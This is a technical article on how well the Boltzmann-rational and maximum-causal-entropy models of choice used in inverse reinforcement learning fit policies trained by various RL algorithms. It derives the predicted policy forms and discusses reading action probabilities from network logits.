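# How well Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy likelihoods fit policies trained by reinforcement learning

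## Softmax models of choice and the agents they are applied to

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. To infer the reward, IRL needs a formula for how probable each action would be if the agent had a given reward. Statisticians call this formula a likelihood, and much of the IRL literature calls it a behavioural model.

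The likelihoods in common use are simple and assume that the agent mostly takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones. Researchers built most of them with people in mind, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) names inferring human preferences as one of the field's main motives. But the formulas contain only states, actions and rewards, so they can also be applied to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Whether they fit such a network is mostly an empirical question.

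### States, rewards and Q-values

Both problems use a Markov decision process to describe the world. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, possibly at random, and gives a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

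The other quantity one needs is the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a): the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies a recursion,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E averages over the states that might come next. The difference between two actions' Q-values in the same state is the action gap. If one of the two is the best available, the gap is the price of taking the other one once and behaving perfectly ever after.

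### Three likelihoods

Most current IRL algorithms assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore calls these the standard behavioural models.

Optimality is the oldest of these models. It gives probability zero to every action whose Q* is below the maximum, and does not specify how the agent chooses among tied actions. If the agent takes even one suboptimal action, its true reward has zero likelihood under the model.

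Boltzmann rationality softens this:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′.

The operation on the right, exponentiating a list of numbers and rescaling them to sum to one, is the softmax. The rationality coefficient β sets the noise. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best action. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities shows how much the formula commits to:

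ln[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = β (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)).

In a Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds of two actions are proportional to the action gap, with the same β in every state. With β = 10, the agent prefers the better action by 2.7 to 1 when the gap is 0.1, and by 148 to 1 when it is 0.5. A policy can make large mistakes less often than small ones and still not fit the model, because its log-odds must also grow with the gap at the rate β.

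Maximum causal entropy starts from an objective instead of a formula for the choice. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), measures how random a choice is: zero for a certain one, ln n for an even choice among n actions. The model assumes that the policy maximises

E[ Σ γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

the usual discounted reward plus a payment of α per unit of entropy at every step. The weight α is the temperature, and it corresponds to 1/β. The policy that solves this problem, the soft-optimal policy, is again a softmax, but of a different function:

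Qsoft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ Vsoft(s′) ]

Vsoft(s) = α ln Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / α)

π(a|s) = exp( (Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s)) / α ).

Vsoft is a smoothed maximum. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that replacing it with the ordinary maximum turns the calculation back into value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy.

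Terminology is inconsistent across papers. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although a larger β means less noise. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey use "softmax" for the smoothed maximum. The most important inconsistency concerns "Boltzmann", which can seriously mislead readers because it refers to different models. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the softmax of Q-values the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, but the Q-values in the paper's main theorem obey the soft recursion, so the policy it characterises is the soft-optimal one.

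### Where the two softmax models part

For example, an agent might start in a state with two actions, with no discounting and α = 0.1, so β = 10. Action A ends the episode with a reward of 1. Action B leads to a second state with 100 actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 0.9.

Under Boltzmann rationality, an action's value depends only on its best continuation. Q* is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the log-odds of B over A are 10 × (−0.1) = −1, and B has probability 0.27. The soft-optimal policy is also rewarded for entropy in the second state, where choosing freely among 100 equal actions adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 and raises the soft value of B to 1.36.

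| Action | Q* | Boltzmann probability | Soft Q-value | Soft-optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.97 |

So with the same reward and temperature, the two models give the higher probability to different actions. An observer who saw B chosen 97% of the time and assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that B is worth 0.36 more than A, when it is worth 0.1 less.

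The 0.97 can also be explained by adding up path weights. With no discounting and no randomness in the environment, the soft-optimal policy gives every complete path a weight of exp(reward/α). One path runs through A and a hundred run through B. Each path through B has a lower weight than the path through A, but any three of them together outweigh it.

The two models still disagree at low temperatures. At α = 0.01 both pick A almost always, but one gives B a probability of about 0.00005 and the other about 0.0045. The odds differ by a factor of 100, and these factors multiply across observed steps in a likelihood. The factors can be much larger in longer problems. When every state has n actions, later entropy can add at most γα ln n / (1 − γ) to a soft Q-value. For n = 4 and γ = 0.99, this could shift the log-odds by as much as 137 in the worst case, where one action leads to free choice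 at every later step and the other leads to no further choice. The models coincide if every action leads to the same amount of later entropy, because the extra term cancels, or if the episode ends after a single choice.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) drew the same contrast with a road map. Three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share a road before they fork. Assigning probabilities to whole paths gives each route a third. Assigning them action by action, as in Boltzmann rationality, gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues regarded the second result as a defect, since equally good routes get different probabilities only because of where the roads branch.

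If the 100 actions in the example are 100 labels for a single button, the soft-optimal policy still takes B 97% of the time, which looks odd for an agent that gains nothing from the labels. Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as the value of having options, and accepts that the axioms behind it fail when actions are redundant or closely related. Which model is right for a given agent depends on how the agent came to choose as it does, and we can't determine that from the formulas alone.

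### Whose noise is it?

For people, the literature has explained the randomness in several incompatible ways while keeping much the same mathematics.

One explanation for softmax choice is that the agent makes errors. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the likelihood proportional to exp(β Q*), writing β as α and describing it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They chose the exponential form because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a better justification. It treats β as a measure of how rational a human is, and derives the model as the maximum-entropy distribution for someone whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average.

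*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used the softmax to model how people infer an agent's goal. In the first experiment, sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The model that best matched their ratings assumed softmax planning with β = 2 and allowed the goal to change along the way. This is good evidence that human observers expect agents to be noisily rational, but it is not evidence about how any agent behaves, because the experimenters drew the dots' paths themselves.

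Ziebart and colleagues used data on the behaviour of taxi drivers, collecting over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. They tested each model on 7,403 held-out trips. The path-counting model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real one in 53% of trips, against 50% for the action-by-action model. Its average log probability was also better, at −6.85 against −7.91, though some of that gap may come from fitting the path model over a restricted set of reasonably good routes, which leaves fewer alternatives to share the probability.

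Maximum causal entropy followed two years later, to handle environments with random outcomes, where an agent can't condition its choice on outcomes it has yet to see. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, presents the aim as predicting human behaviour from few examples. The method chooses the distribution with the highest causal entropy that still reproduces the average features of the observed behaviour. This distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any predictor. Entropy here represents the modeller's ignorance, and the derivation doesn't require the person being modelled to enjoy variety. Later work often treats entropy as part of the agent's own objective. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), for example, assumes that the demonstrations come from a policy that maximises reward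 plus entropy.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a fourth account, used in economics, in which a person chooses deterministically but looks random because the observer doesn't see everything the person knows. If the unobserved part consists of additive shocks with an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the same soft Q-values.

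### Why a trained network is a different subject

It is much easier to decide among these accounts for a trained network than for a person. The observer can log all of the network's inputs, so there is no need to attribute its behavior to hidden information. The randomness comes from an algorithm whose code can be inspected, such as one that occasionally substitutes a random action or one that samples from the network's output probabilities. If the network outputs probabilities, the observer can also read π(a|s) directly for any state, including states the agent would rarely visit, whereas a person cannot report the exact probability of each choice.

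Many policy networks end in a softmax layer, but that alone does not make them Boltzmann-rational. Any distribution that gives every action some probability is the softmax of some list of numbers. A policy is Boltzmann-rational only if those numbers equal β Q*, up to a constant in each state, and whether they do depends on what the network learned in training.

In early work, Ramachandran and Amir explicitly allowed the expert to be an agent trained by reinforcement learning, provided it was no longer exploring with random actions. They tested their method on Q-learning agents stopped slightly short of the optimal policy, in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, and recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. The experiment compared the two inference methods but didn't check whether the agents' mistakes followed the exponential formula.

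The best-known comparison of human and machine demonstrations is in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents to imitate demonstrations, using a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the imitations from the demonstrations. For two simulated tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand, they had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained agent. The best design choices depended on the source. With human data, smaller and more heavily regularised discriminators worked better, and showing the discriminator actions as well as states reduced performance, though it usually helped with machine data. They list several likely reasons, including that humans pause to think, act in several distinct ways in the same state, and base their choices on more than the current state.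 They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

The study covered only two tasks, and some of the hammer demonstrations looked like failures. Skalse and Abate cite it as showing that human data differ from data synthesised under the standard models. This slightly overstates the finding, because Orsini and colleagues compared people with trained agents and did not test whether those agents obeyed any of the three formulas. They were warning researchers who use agents to test methods meant for people. The same difference between people and agents also means that how well a likelihood fits people is weak evidence of how well it fits agents.

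The agents also come in several kinds. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q* and takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it acts at random a small fraction ε of the time. Soft actor-critic trains a policy to maximise reward plus entropy, the same objective that defines maximum causal entropy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly, in limited steps towards actions that did better than expected, often with a bonus for randomness in the current state alone. Language models are also policies, with the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on human preferences or on answers that a program can check.

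## What each training objective predicts about the final policy

We can use the objective and update rule in an agent's training code to derive the policy that fully successful training would produce. This gives a likelihood to test, and often a value for β, before anyone has looked at the agent's behaviour. The derivations mostly assume exact gradients and a tabular policy, which stores a separate number for every action in every state. A neural network trained on samples satisfies neither assumption, so the derived likelihood may be wrong for such an agent.

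Most training objectives lead to a softmax of some Q-function. These Q-functions differ in the behaviour they assume after the first action. Q* assumes optimal behaviour, while the soft Q-function assumes behaviour that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a and then following the policy π, including its mistakes. Its average over the policy's choices is V^π(s), and the difference A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the action's advantage.

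### Reward plus discounted entropy

Soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning maximise reward plus α times the entropy of every present and future choice. To find the best policy, suppose one already knew Vsoft(s′), the highest value of this objective from each next state, and therefore Qsoft(s, a). The choice in state s is then a one-step problem: pick probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) [ Qsoft(s, a) − α ln π(a) ].

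Now let p(a) = exp(Qsoft(s, a)/α) / Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all actions. Rearranging gives Qsoft(s, a) = α ln p(a) + α ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

α ln Z − α Σ π(a) ln[ π(a) / p(a) ].

The sum is the KL divergence between π and p, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. So the best policy is p, the softmax of the soft Q-function, and its value is α ln Z, the smoothed maximum Vsoft(s). This recovers the earlier recursion for Qsoft and Vsoft, known as the soft Bellman equation.

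*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the same argument for a problem with one state. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proves that the equation has only one solution, so the reward, α and γ determine the whole policy, which is desirable in a likelihood.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent also converges to this solution exponentially fast, given exact gradients, a tabular softmax policy, a small enough step size and a starting distribution that covers every state. Convergence can still be slow, because the rate depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any action during training. The theorem applies only when the objective includes future entropy.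 Network approximation error and sampled data will move a real agent away from the solution, and the size of that deviation has to be measured.

The prediction depends only on the ratio of reward to α, so β = 1/α holds when reward is measured in the units the algorithm received, after any clipping or normalisation.

The other is whether the code adds an entropy bonus or subtracts α times the KL divergence from the uniform policy. In a state with n actions the two differ by a constant, α ln n per step. That constant is harmless if every state has the same number of actions and no action can end the episode early. Otherwise it changes the policy. In the earlier example, where action B led to 100 equally good actions, the penalty version cancels the 0.46 that B gained from later entropy, and its probability falls from 97% to 27%. Schulman and colleagues saw a large effect in Atari video games,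 where their soft Q-learning agents did better with the bonus than with the penalty. They point out that a constant payment per step encourages longer episodes. (If the penalty refers to some other policy, as it does for many language models, that policy multiplies the softmax.)

### An entropy bonus for the current state only

Many policy-gradient programs contain an entropy term that looks the same and has a different solution. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Policy Gradient and Q-Learning*, write the update as

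E[ Q^π(s, a) ∇ ln π(a|s) ] + α E[ ∇H(π(·|s)) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The second term makes the policy more random in the states it visits. It gives no credit to an action for leading to a state where more randomness is possible, because Q^π contains only rewards.

Training stops changing the policy when the update is zero. In the tabular case one can adjust the probabilities in a single state, so long as they still sum to one, and the update vanishes only if

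Q^π(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) = c(s)

for every action, with the same constant c(s) for all of them. Averaging both sides over the policy's choices gives c(s) = V^π(s) + αH(s), where H(s) is the entropy in state s. Hence

π(a|s) = exp( A^π(s, a)/α − H(s) ).

The final policy is a softmax of its own advantages, so the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q^π values divided by α. The same formula holds with Q* in place of Q^π for a Boltzmann-rational policy, and with Qsoft for a soft-optimal policy.

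All three predictions differ in a variant of the earlier example. Action A still ends the episode with a reward of 1, and action B still leads to a second state with 100 actions. One of those actions now gives a reward of 0.9, and the other 99 give 0.7. There is no discounting, and α = 0.1.

| Model | Value assigned to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational (Q*) | 0.90 | 0.27 |
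| Soft-optimal (Qsoft) | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| One-step entropy bonus (Q^π) | 0.71 | 0.05 |

In the second state, the three models give the same action probabilities because nothing follows that choice. Each gives the best of the 100 actions a probability of only 7%. Under Boltzmann rationality, the value of B is calculated as if the best action were always chosen later. The one-step bonus model lowers B's value to account for later mistakes. The soft-optimal model also includes the reward lost to those mistakes, but adds a larger bonus for the randomness that causes them.

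How much this matters depends on α. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the Bellman error of Q^π, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the optimal Bellman equation, is at most nα/e for n actions. A softmax takes an action whose value is x below the best with probability at most exp(−x/α), and x exp(−x/α) never exceeds α/e, so each action contributes at most α/e to the error. With four actions and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.015. The bound shrinks to zero with α, so Q^π tends to Q*.

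Having Q^π close to Q* isn't quite enough for inference, because the log-odds divide the values by α. Errors can also build up over the episode by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and four actions, the bound allows the log-odds to differ from the Boltzmann-rational ones by about 146, however small α is. This worst case requires later action gaps of about the same size as α. In a fixed problem, once α is well below every nonzero gap, mistakes become exponentially rare, Q^π approaches Q* faster than α shrinks, and the log-odds converge to β times the action gap. A small one-step bonus therefore leads towards Boltzmann rationality rather than maximum causal entropy. I expect the approximation to be poor in games where a single action seldom matters, since the gaps there are tiny.

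The equation may also have more than one solution, because the policy appears on both sides of it. Frequent mistakes later on can shrink the gaps between the Q-values of current actions, and smaller gaps lead to more mistakes. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 in which two sets of Q-values satisfy the equation for a range of β. At β = 16.55 they ran SARSA, an algorithm that learns the Q-values of the policy it follows, and its estimates kept bouncing between the two solutions. When they replaced the averaging step with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which is the soft Bellman backup up to a constant, only one solution remained.

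Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, connect this result to policy gradients, where the one-step bonus leads to solutions of the first kind and maximum entropy training leads to solutions of the second. They also note that the one-step method has no global objective, though each update raises a lower bound on the maximum entropy objective if consecutive policies stay close. The reward and α may therefore not determine the policy. Two training runs could end at different solutions, so a likelihood for such agents would need a rule for choosing between them.

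When a network replaces the table, the fixed-point formula becomes an approximation, and O'Donoghue and colleagues show that training then removes only the errors that the network's parameters can correct. They used the formula to read Q-values off a policy and train on them. The combined algorithm had the best score in 34 Atari games, against 10 for Q-learning and 7 for A3C, the standard policy-gradient agent. This shows that the formula is useful for training, but it gives little evidence about the form of ordinary policies, because the added update changes the policy being trained. They didn't measure how closely ordinary agents match the formula.

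### What the equivalence theorem covers

The theorem in the paper by Schulman and colleagues equates the expected gradient of soft Q-learning with a policy gradient plus a gradient for fitting the value function. It does not show that policy-gradient agents are soft-optimal, although readers sometimes take it as proof of this. The equality requires that a single Q-function define both the policy and the value function, that the agent sample its actions from the current policy, and that the returns include entropy at later steps. The calculation also holds the distribution of visited states and actions fixed, and the value-fitting term must have a weight of 1/α relative to the policy gradient.

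Common practice violates at least two of these conditions. The usual update uses the one-step entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues call naive because it ignores how an action affects later entropy. At the usual α of 0.01, the value-fitting term would also need a weight of 100, but they normally used 0.5. When they tried 100, learning became unstable for both methods.

"Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning" compares a one-step entropy bonus with including entropy in the returns on Atari, training for 320 million frames with α = 0.01. Including entropy in the returns scored about the same or slightly better. Similar scores don't imply similar action probabilities, which a likelihood has to get right.

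### No entropy term: β as a measure of training time

An objective without an entropy term has no temperature, and its optimal policy can be deterministic. But training stops after a finite number of steps, and for one algorithm the policy at that point has a simple form.

Natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy with step size η, the update is

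ln π_{k+1}(a|s) = ln π_k(a|s) + η A^{π_k}(s, a) − constant(s).

Each step adds η times the current advantages to the logits, the inputs to the final softmax. After T steps from a uniform policy, the logits equal η times the sum of the advantages from those steps.

With only one state and no future, the advantage of an action is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average changes during training, but at each step it is the same for every action, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is

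π_T(a) = exp(ηT r(a)) / Σ exp(ηT r(a′)).

This policy is exactly Boltzmann-rational, with β equal to the step size η times the number of updates T, whereas in models of people β is supposed to reflect competence or care. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, then after 100 updates β is 10 and the agent picks the worse action 27% of the time. After 1,000 updates, β is 100 and it picks the worse action 0.0045% of the time. Checkpoints saved during training make this easy to test, because doubling the number of updates should double the log-odds between any two actions.

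In a problem with many states, the log-odds of two actions equal η times the sum of their Q^π differences over training. These differences change as the agent gets better at the decisions that follow, but the sum still includes the differences from early in training, when the agent was worse at them.

Suppose A gives a reward of 1 immediately, while B leads to a choice among 100 actions, only one of which gives a reward, also of 1. A and B are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would choose each half the time. Early in training, however, B's expected reward is only 0.01, because the agent picks the rewarded action once in a hundred tries. By the time it has learned to pick that action reliably, B's logit is ln 100 below A's, and later training doesn't close this gap. With small update steps, the final policy chooses B about 1% of the time.

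Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, found the general rule. In the limit of small steps, let t = ηT be the total training time. The policy at time t is then exactly the one that maximises

E[ Σ γ^k ( reward at step k − (1/t) × KL divergence from the starting policy ) ].

An agent trained on plain reward passes through a series of soft-optimal policies. At training time t, the temperature is 1/t, and the starting policy replaces the uniform policy used above. In problems with many states, the policy is no longer a softmax of Q*, but it is still a softmax of a soft Q-function. A two-stage problem shows where the smoothed maximum in the soft Q-function comes from. In the second stage, the average reward at time t is the derivative of ln Σ exp(t r(a)) with respect to t. Integrating this average over training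 therefore gives the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is the smoothed maximum.

This result is the best theoretical reason I know of for applying a maximum entropy likelihood to agents trained without an entropy term, but the theorem requires exact advantages. Its KL term also measures divergence from the starting policy, which is far from uniform if the agent began as a pretrained model. Even when the starting policy is uniform, the constant α ln n from before matters if episodes can end or states have different numbers of actions.

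The softmax of Q* remains a fair first approximation late in training. From a uniform start with n actions, the log-odds at training time t differ from t times the action gap by at most γ ln n/(1 − γ), a bound that doesn't grow with t. For steps of finite size, Müller and Cayci prove a looser bound, which may grow with the logarithm of the number of steps T, while the main term grows linearly with T. With step size η, the log-odds plotted against the action gap should then fall close to a line of slope ηT where the gap is large, but may not where it is small.

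Müller and Cayci prove that when several policies are optimal, the small-step version of the method converges to the one with the smallest discounted KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy is uniform, this divergence is a constant minus the discounted entropy, so the method converges to the optimal policy with the highest discounted entropy. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) earlier studied an unregularised algorithm in a setting with linear structure. According to Müller and Cayci, its bound guarantees that the probability of an optimal action falls no faster than 1/k after k steps, but doesn't identify the final policy.

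In a road-map example from Ziebart and colleagues, two of three equally good routes share a road. If these routes are the only choices, an agent that starts by choosing uniformly at each junction is already optimal and receives no gradient. It therefore continues to take the routes 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, a split that Ziebart and colleagues regarded as a defect of Boltzmann rationality.

### The ordinary gradient

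Ordinary policy gradient doesn't produce a Boltzmann policy even with one state. Mei and colleagues write its update as

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η π(a) (r(a) − average reward),

where θ(a) is the logit of action a. The extra factor π(a) arises because the agent learns about an action in proportion to how often it takes it. As a bad action becomes rare its logit almost stops moving.

The case of two actions and small steps has an exact solution. From an even start, the log-odds δ satisfy

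e^δ − e^(−δ) + 2δ = 2 × gap × ηT.

After long training, the log-odds δ are roughly ln(2 × gap × ηT), so they grow with the logarithm of the gap rather than in proportion to it. With ηT = 1,000, a gap of 0.1 gives log-odds of 5.2 and a gap of 0.5 gives 6.9. A Boltzmann model fitted to the first pair of actions would have β = 52, and one fitted to the second would have β = 14. Natural policy gradient would give log-odds of 100 and 500 for the same gaps.

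Uneven starting probabilities can even leave a worse action more likely than a better one. Mei and colleagues simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. A policy taken from that period would give the 0.9 action a higher probability than the 1.0 action, which is impossible under a Boltzmann-rational model with any positive β.

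With many states, the gradient also depends on how often the policy visits each state. The agent learns more slowly in states it rarely reaches, so even a rough β would vary from state to state.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) proves that ordinary policy gradient converges more slowly than exponentially for any constant step size, however large, while natural policy gradient converges exponentially. The paper describes PPO as closely related to natural policy gradient, which is some reason to expect PPO's logits to accumulate advantages too, although clipping interrupts this. For a neural network policy, we can say only that a natural-gradient step changes the log-probabilities of the sampled actions to match the scaled advantages as closely as the parameters allow. Schulman and colleagues show this by writing the step as a least-squares problem.

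### Greedy value learning

Q-learning estimates Q* using a target that takes the maximum over next actions and has no entropy term. As Nachum and colleagues note, the optimal policy for plain reward puts probability 1 on the best action if there is only one. An agent that acts greedily on its estimates therefore has no temperature to recover. When a DQN explores with an ε-greedy policy, it takes each inferior action with the same probability, ε/n for n actions, whether that action is slightly worse or disastrous.

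The final policy depends on both the rule for learning values and the rule for choosing actions, which can be set separately. Schulman and colleagues trained some DQN agents with the soft backup but had them explore with ε-greedy choices. Some Q-learning agents instead pick actions from a softmax of their estimated Q-values, which O'Donoghue and colleagues call Boltzmann exploration. If such an agent learns with the max backup and its estimates are accurate, it is Boltzmann-rational by construction, with a β that the programmer chose. This is the only method covered here that gives exact Boltzmann rationality in problems with many states. If the agent instead learns the values of its own noisy policy, as SARSA does, its policy is a softmax of Q^π.

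The table assumes that training succeeded, or for the rows without entropy, that it ran for T steps of size η.

| Training objective and method | Predicted form of the policy | Meaning of β |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus discounted entropy | Softmax of the soft Q-function, with one solution | 1/α, set in the code |
| Policy gradient with a one-step entropy bonus | Softmax of the policy's own Q^π, possibly with several solutions; close to Boltzmann-rational when α is far below the action gaps | 1/α, set in the code |
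| Natural policy gradient on plain reward, one state, uniform start | Exactly Boltzmann-rational | ηT, the length of training |
| Natural policy gradient on plain reward, many states, small steps | Starting policy times the exponential of β times a soft Q-function that penalises divergence from the start | ηT, the length of training |
| Ordinary policy gradient on plain reward | No softmax of values; depends on the start and on how often the agent visits each state | No single value |
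| Q-learning with greedy or ε-greedy action choice | Best action, plus uniform noise of size ε | None |
| Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration | Boltzmann-rational, if the estimates are accurate | 1/temperature, set in the code |

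## Querying a policy for exact action probabilities and setting up a test

Each of these predictions is a formula for action probabilities, and anyone with the network can compute the actual probabilities exactly. The comparison still needs care because the same network can define several policies, and because both softmax models can fit any policy that gives every action nonzero probability if the reward is unrestricted.

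### Reading probabilities from the network

With discrete actions, a policy network usually outputs one logit per action, and the log-odds of two actions are the difference between their logits. It is best to compute the log-odds directly from the logits, without the softmax, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability below about e^(−103) rounds to zero, and one of the natural-gradient examples above had log-odds of 500. A DQN outputs estimated Q-values instead of logits, so its action probabilities depend on the rule the code uses to pick an action.

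For a continuous action, such as a motor torque, the network typically outputs the mean m and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Single actions then have densities instead of probabilities, and the log-odds of actions a and b become

[ (b − m)² − (a − m)² ] / (2σ²).

Densities depend on units. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians lowers every log density by 4.05. The shift cancels in the log-odds but changes the entropy, which matters if episodes can end early. Many programs also squash the action into a fixed range with the tanh function. This divides each density by the slope of the function at that action, so the log-odds of squashed actions differ from those of the raw actions, and the formula above needs a correction for the slopes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines soft-optimal densities relative to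 a reference measure, which is a fixed way of measuring the size of a set of actions. A policy can therefore be soft-optimal in squashed coordinates but not in raw ones. The right coordinates for the test are those in which the training code computed the entropy.

The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic in the action, so the fit can be exact only if the soft Q-function is also quadratic in the action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works through one such case, with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The soft-optimal policy there is normal, with a mean linear in the state and a constant variance. In most other problems, restricting the policy to a normal distribution causes some misfit by itself.

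The deployed policy often differs from the one used in training. Many programs sample actions during training and afterwards take only the most probable one. Others add exploration noise in training, lower the sampling temperature in deployment, or remove illegal actions after the network has run. The predictions in the previous section concern the policy that the algorithm was optimising, but someone inferring a reward from behaviour sees the deployed policy, so recording both is useful.

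Lowering the sampling temperature and training with a smaller α also have different effects on a soft-optimal agent. In the first example, with actions A and B, the agent trained at α = 0.1 chose B over A with log-odds of 3.6. Sampling from that agent at half the temperature doubles the log-odds to 7.2. An agent trained at α = 0.05 would have log-odds of only 2.6, because the smaller α reduces the entropy bonus for having 100 actions to choose from. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the two changes have the same effect.

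The tester also has to choose which states to query. States from the agent's own episodes are the natural place to start, because training shaped the network there. The network also outputs exact probabilities in states the agent never reached, but these are extrapolations that training never corrected. Forcing one unusual action and then letting the agent continue produces an intermediate group. It makes sense to measure the misfit separately for each of the three groups. If the network has memory, the tester must also supply the history that led to the state, because the probabilities depend on it.

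### What sampled actions miss

With the logits, one pass through the network gives the exact probability of each action in a state. An observer who instead estimates an action's probability p from N choices in that state gets ln p with a standard error of about 1/√(Np), so getting it to within 0.1 takes about 100 observations of that action. With β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes an action worth 1 less than the best one about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best one, so 100 observations would need about 2.2 million visits to the state.

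The candidate likelihoods differ most on these rare actions. As the action gap grows, the log-odds rise in proportion to it under Boltzmann rationality, rise roughly with its logarithm after ordinary policy gradient, and stay the same for an ε-greedy agent. An observer who sees only common actions has data mostly on small gaps, where these curves are hard to tell apart.

An action that never appears is worse, because its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) estimates probabilities by counting, clips the logarithms, and skips actions whose estimated probability is below a small threshold. The reward inferred for an unseen action then depends more on the clipping rule than on the agent.

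Theoretical guarantees for sampled data largely don't cover rare actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) estimates the policy from one long run and then reconstructs a reward. Its bounds assume a minimum probability for every action, and they weight errors by how often the agent takes each action. An error of 5 in the log-probability of an action with probability 0.0001 therefore adds only 0.0025 to the weighted squared error.

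Convergence can be slow even on this lenient measure. If the soft Q-function has smoothness k and the state has d dimensions, the squared error falls as N^(−2k/(d + 2k)), apart from logarithmic factors, and Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a better exponent. With k = 1, halving the squared error takes 8 times as much data in 4 dimensions and 64 times as much in 10.

Stronger assumptions about the reward give faster convergence. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the estimated weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. The result holds even if no such reward explains the agent, but the estimates then converge to the best-fitting weights, so more data shrinks the error bars without reducing the misfit.

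*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error in the inferred reward into a part from estimating the policy and a part from estimating a Q-function. Access to the logits removes the first part. However, training rarely updates the logit of an action that the agent almost never takes, so part of its value may be left over from initialisation rather than learned. Comparing these logits across agents trained from different random seeds gives an idea of how large that part is.

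### From probabilities to a reward

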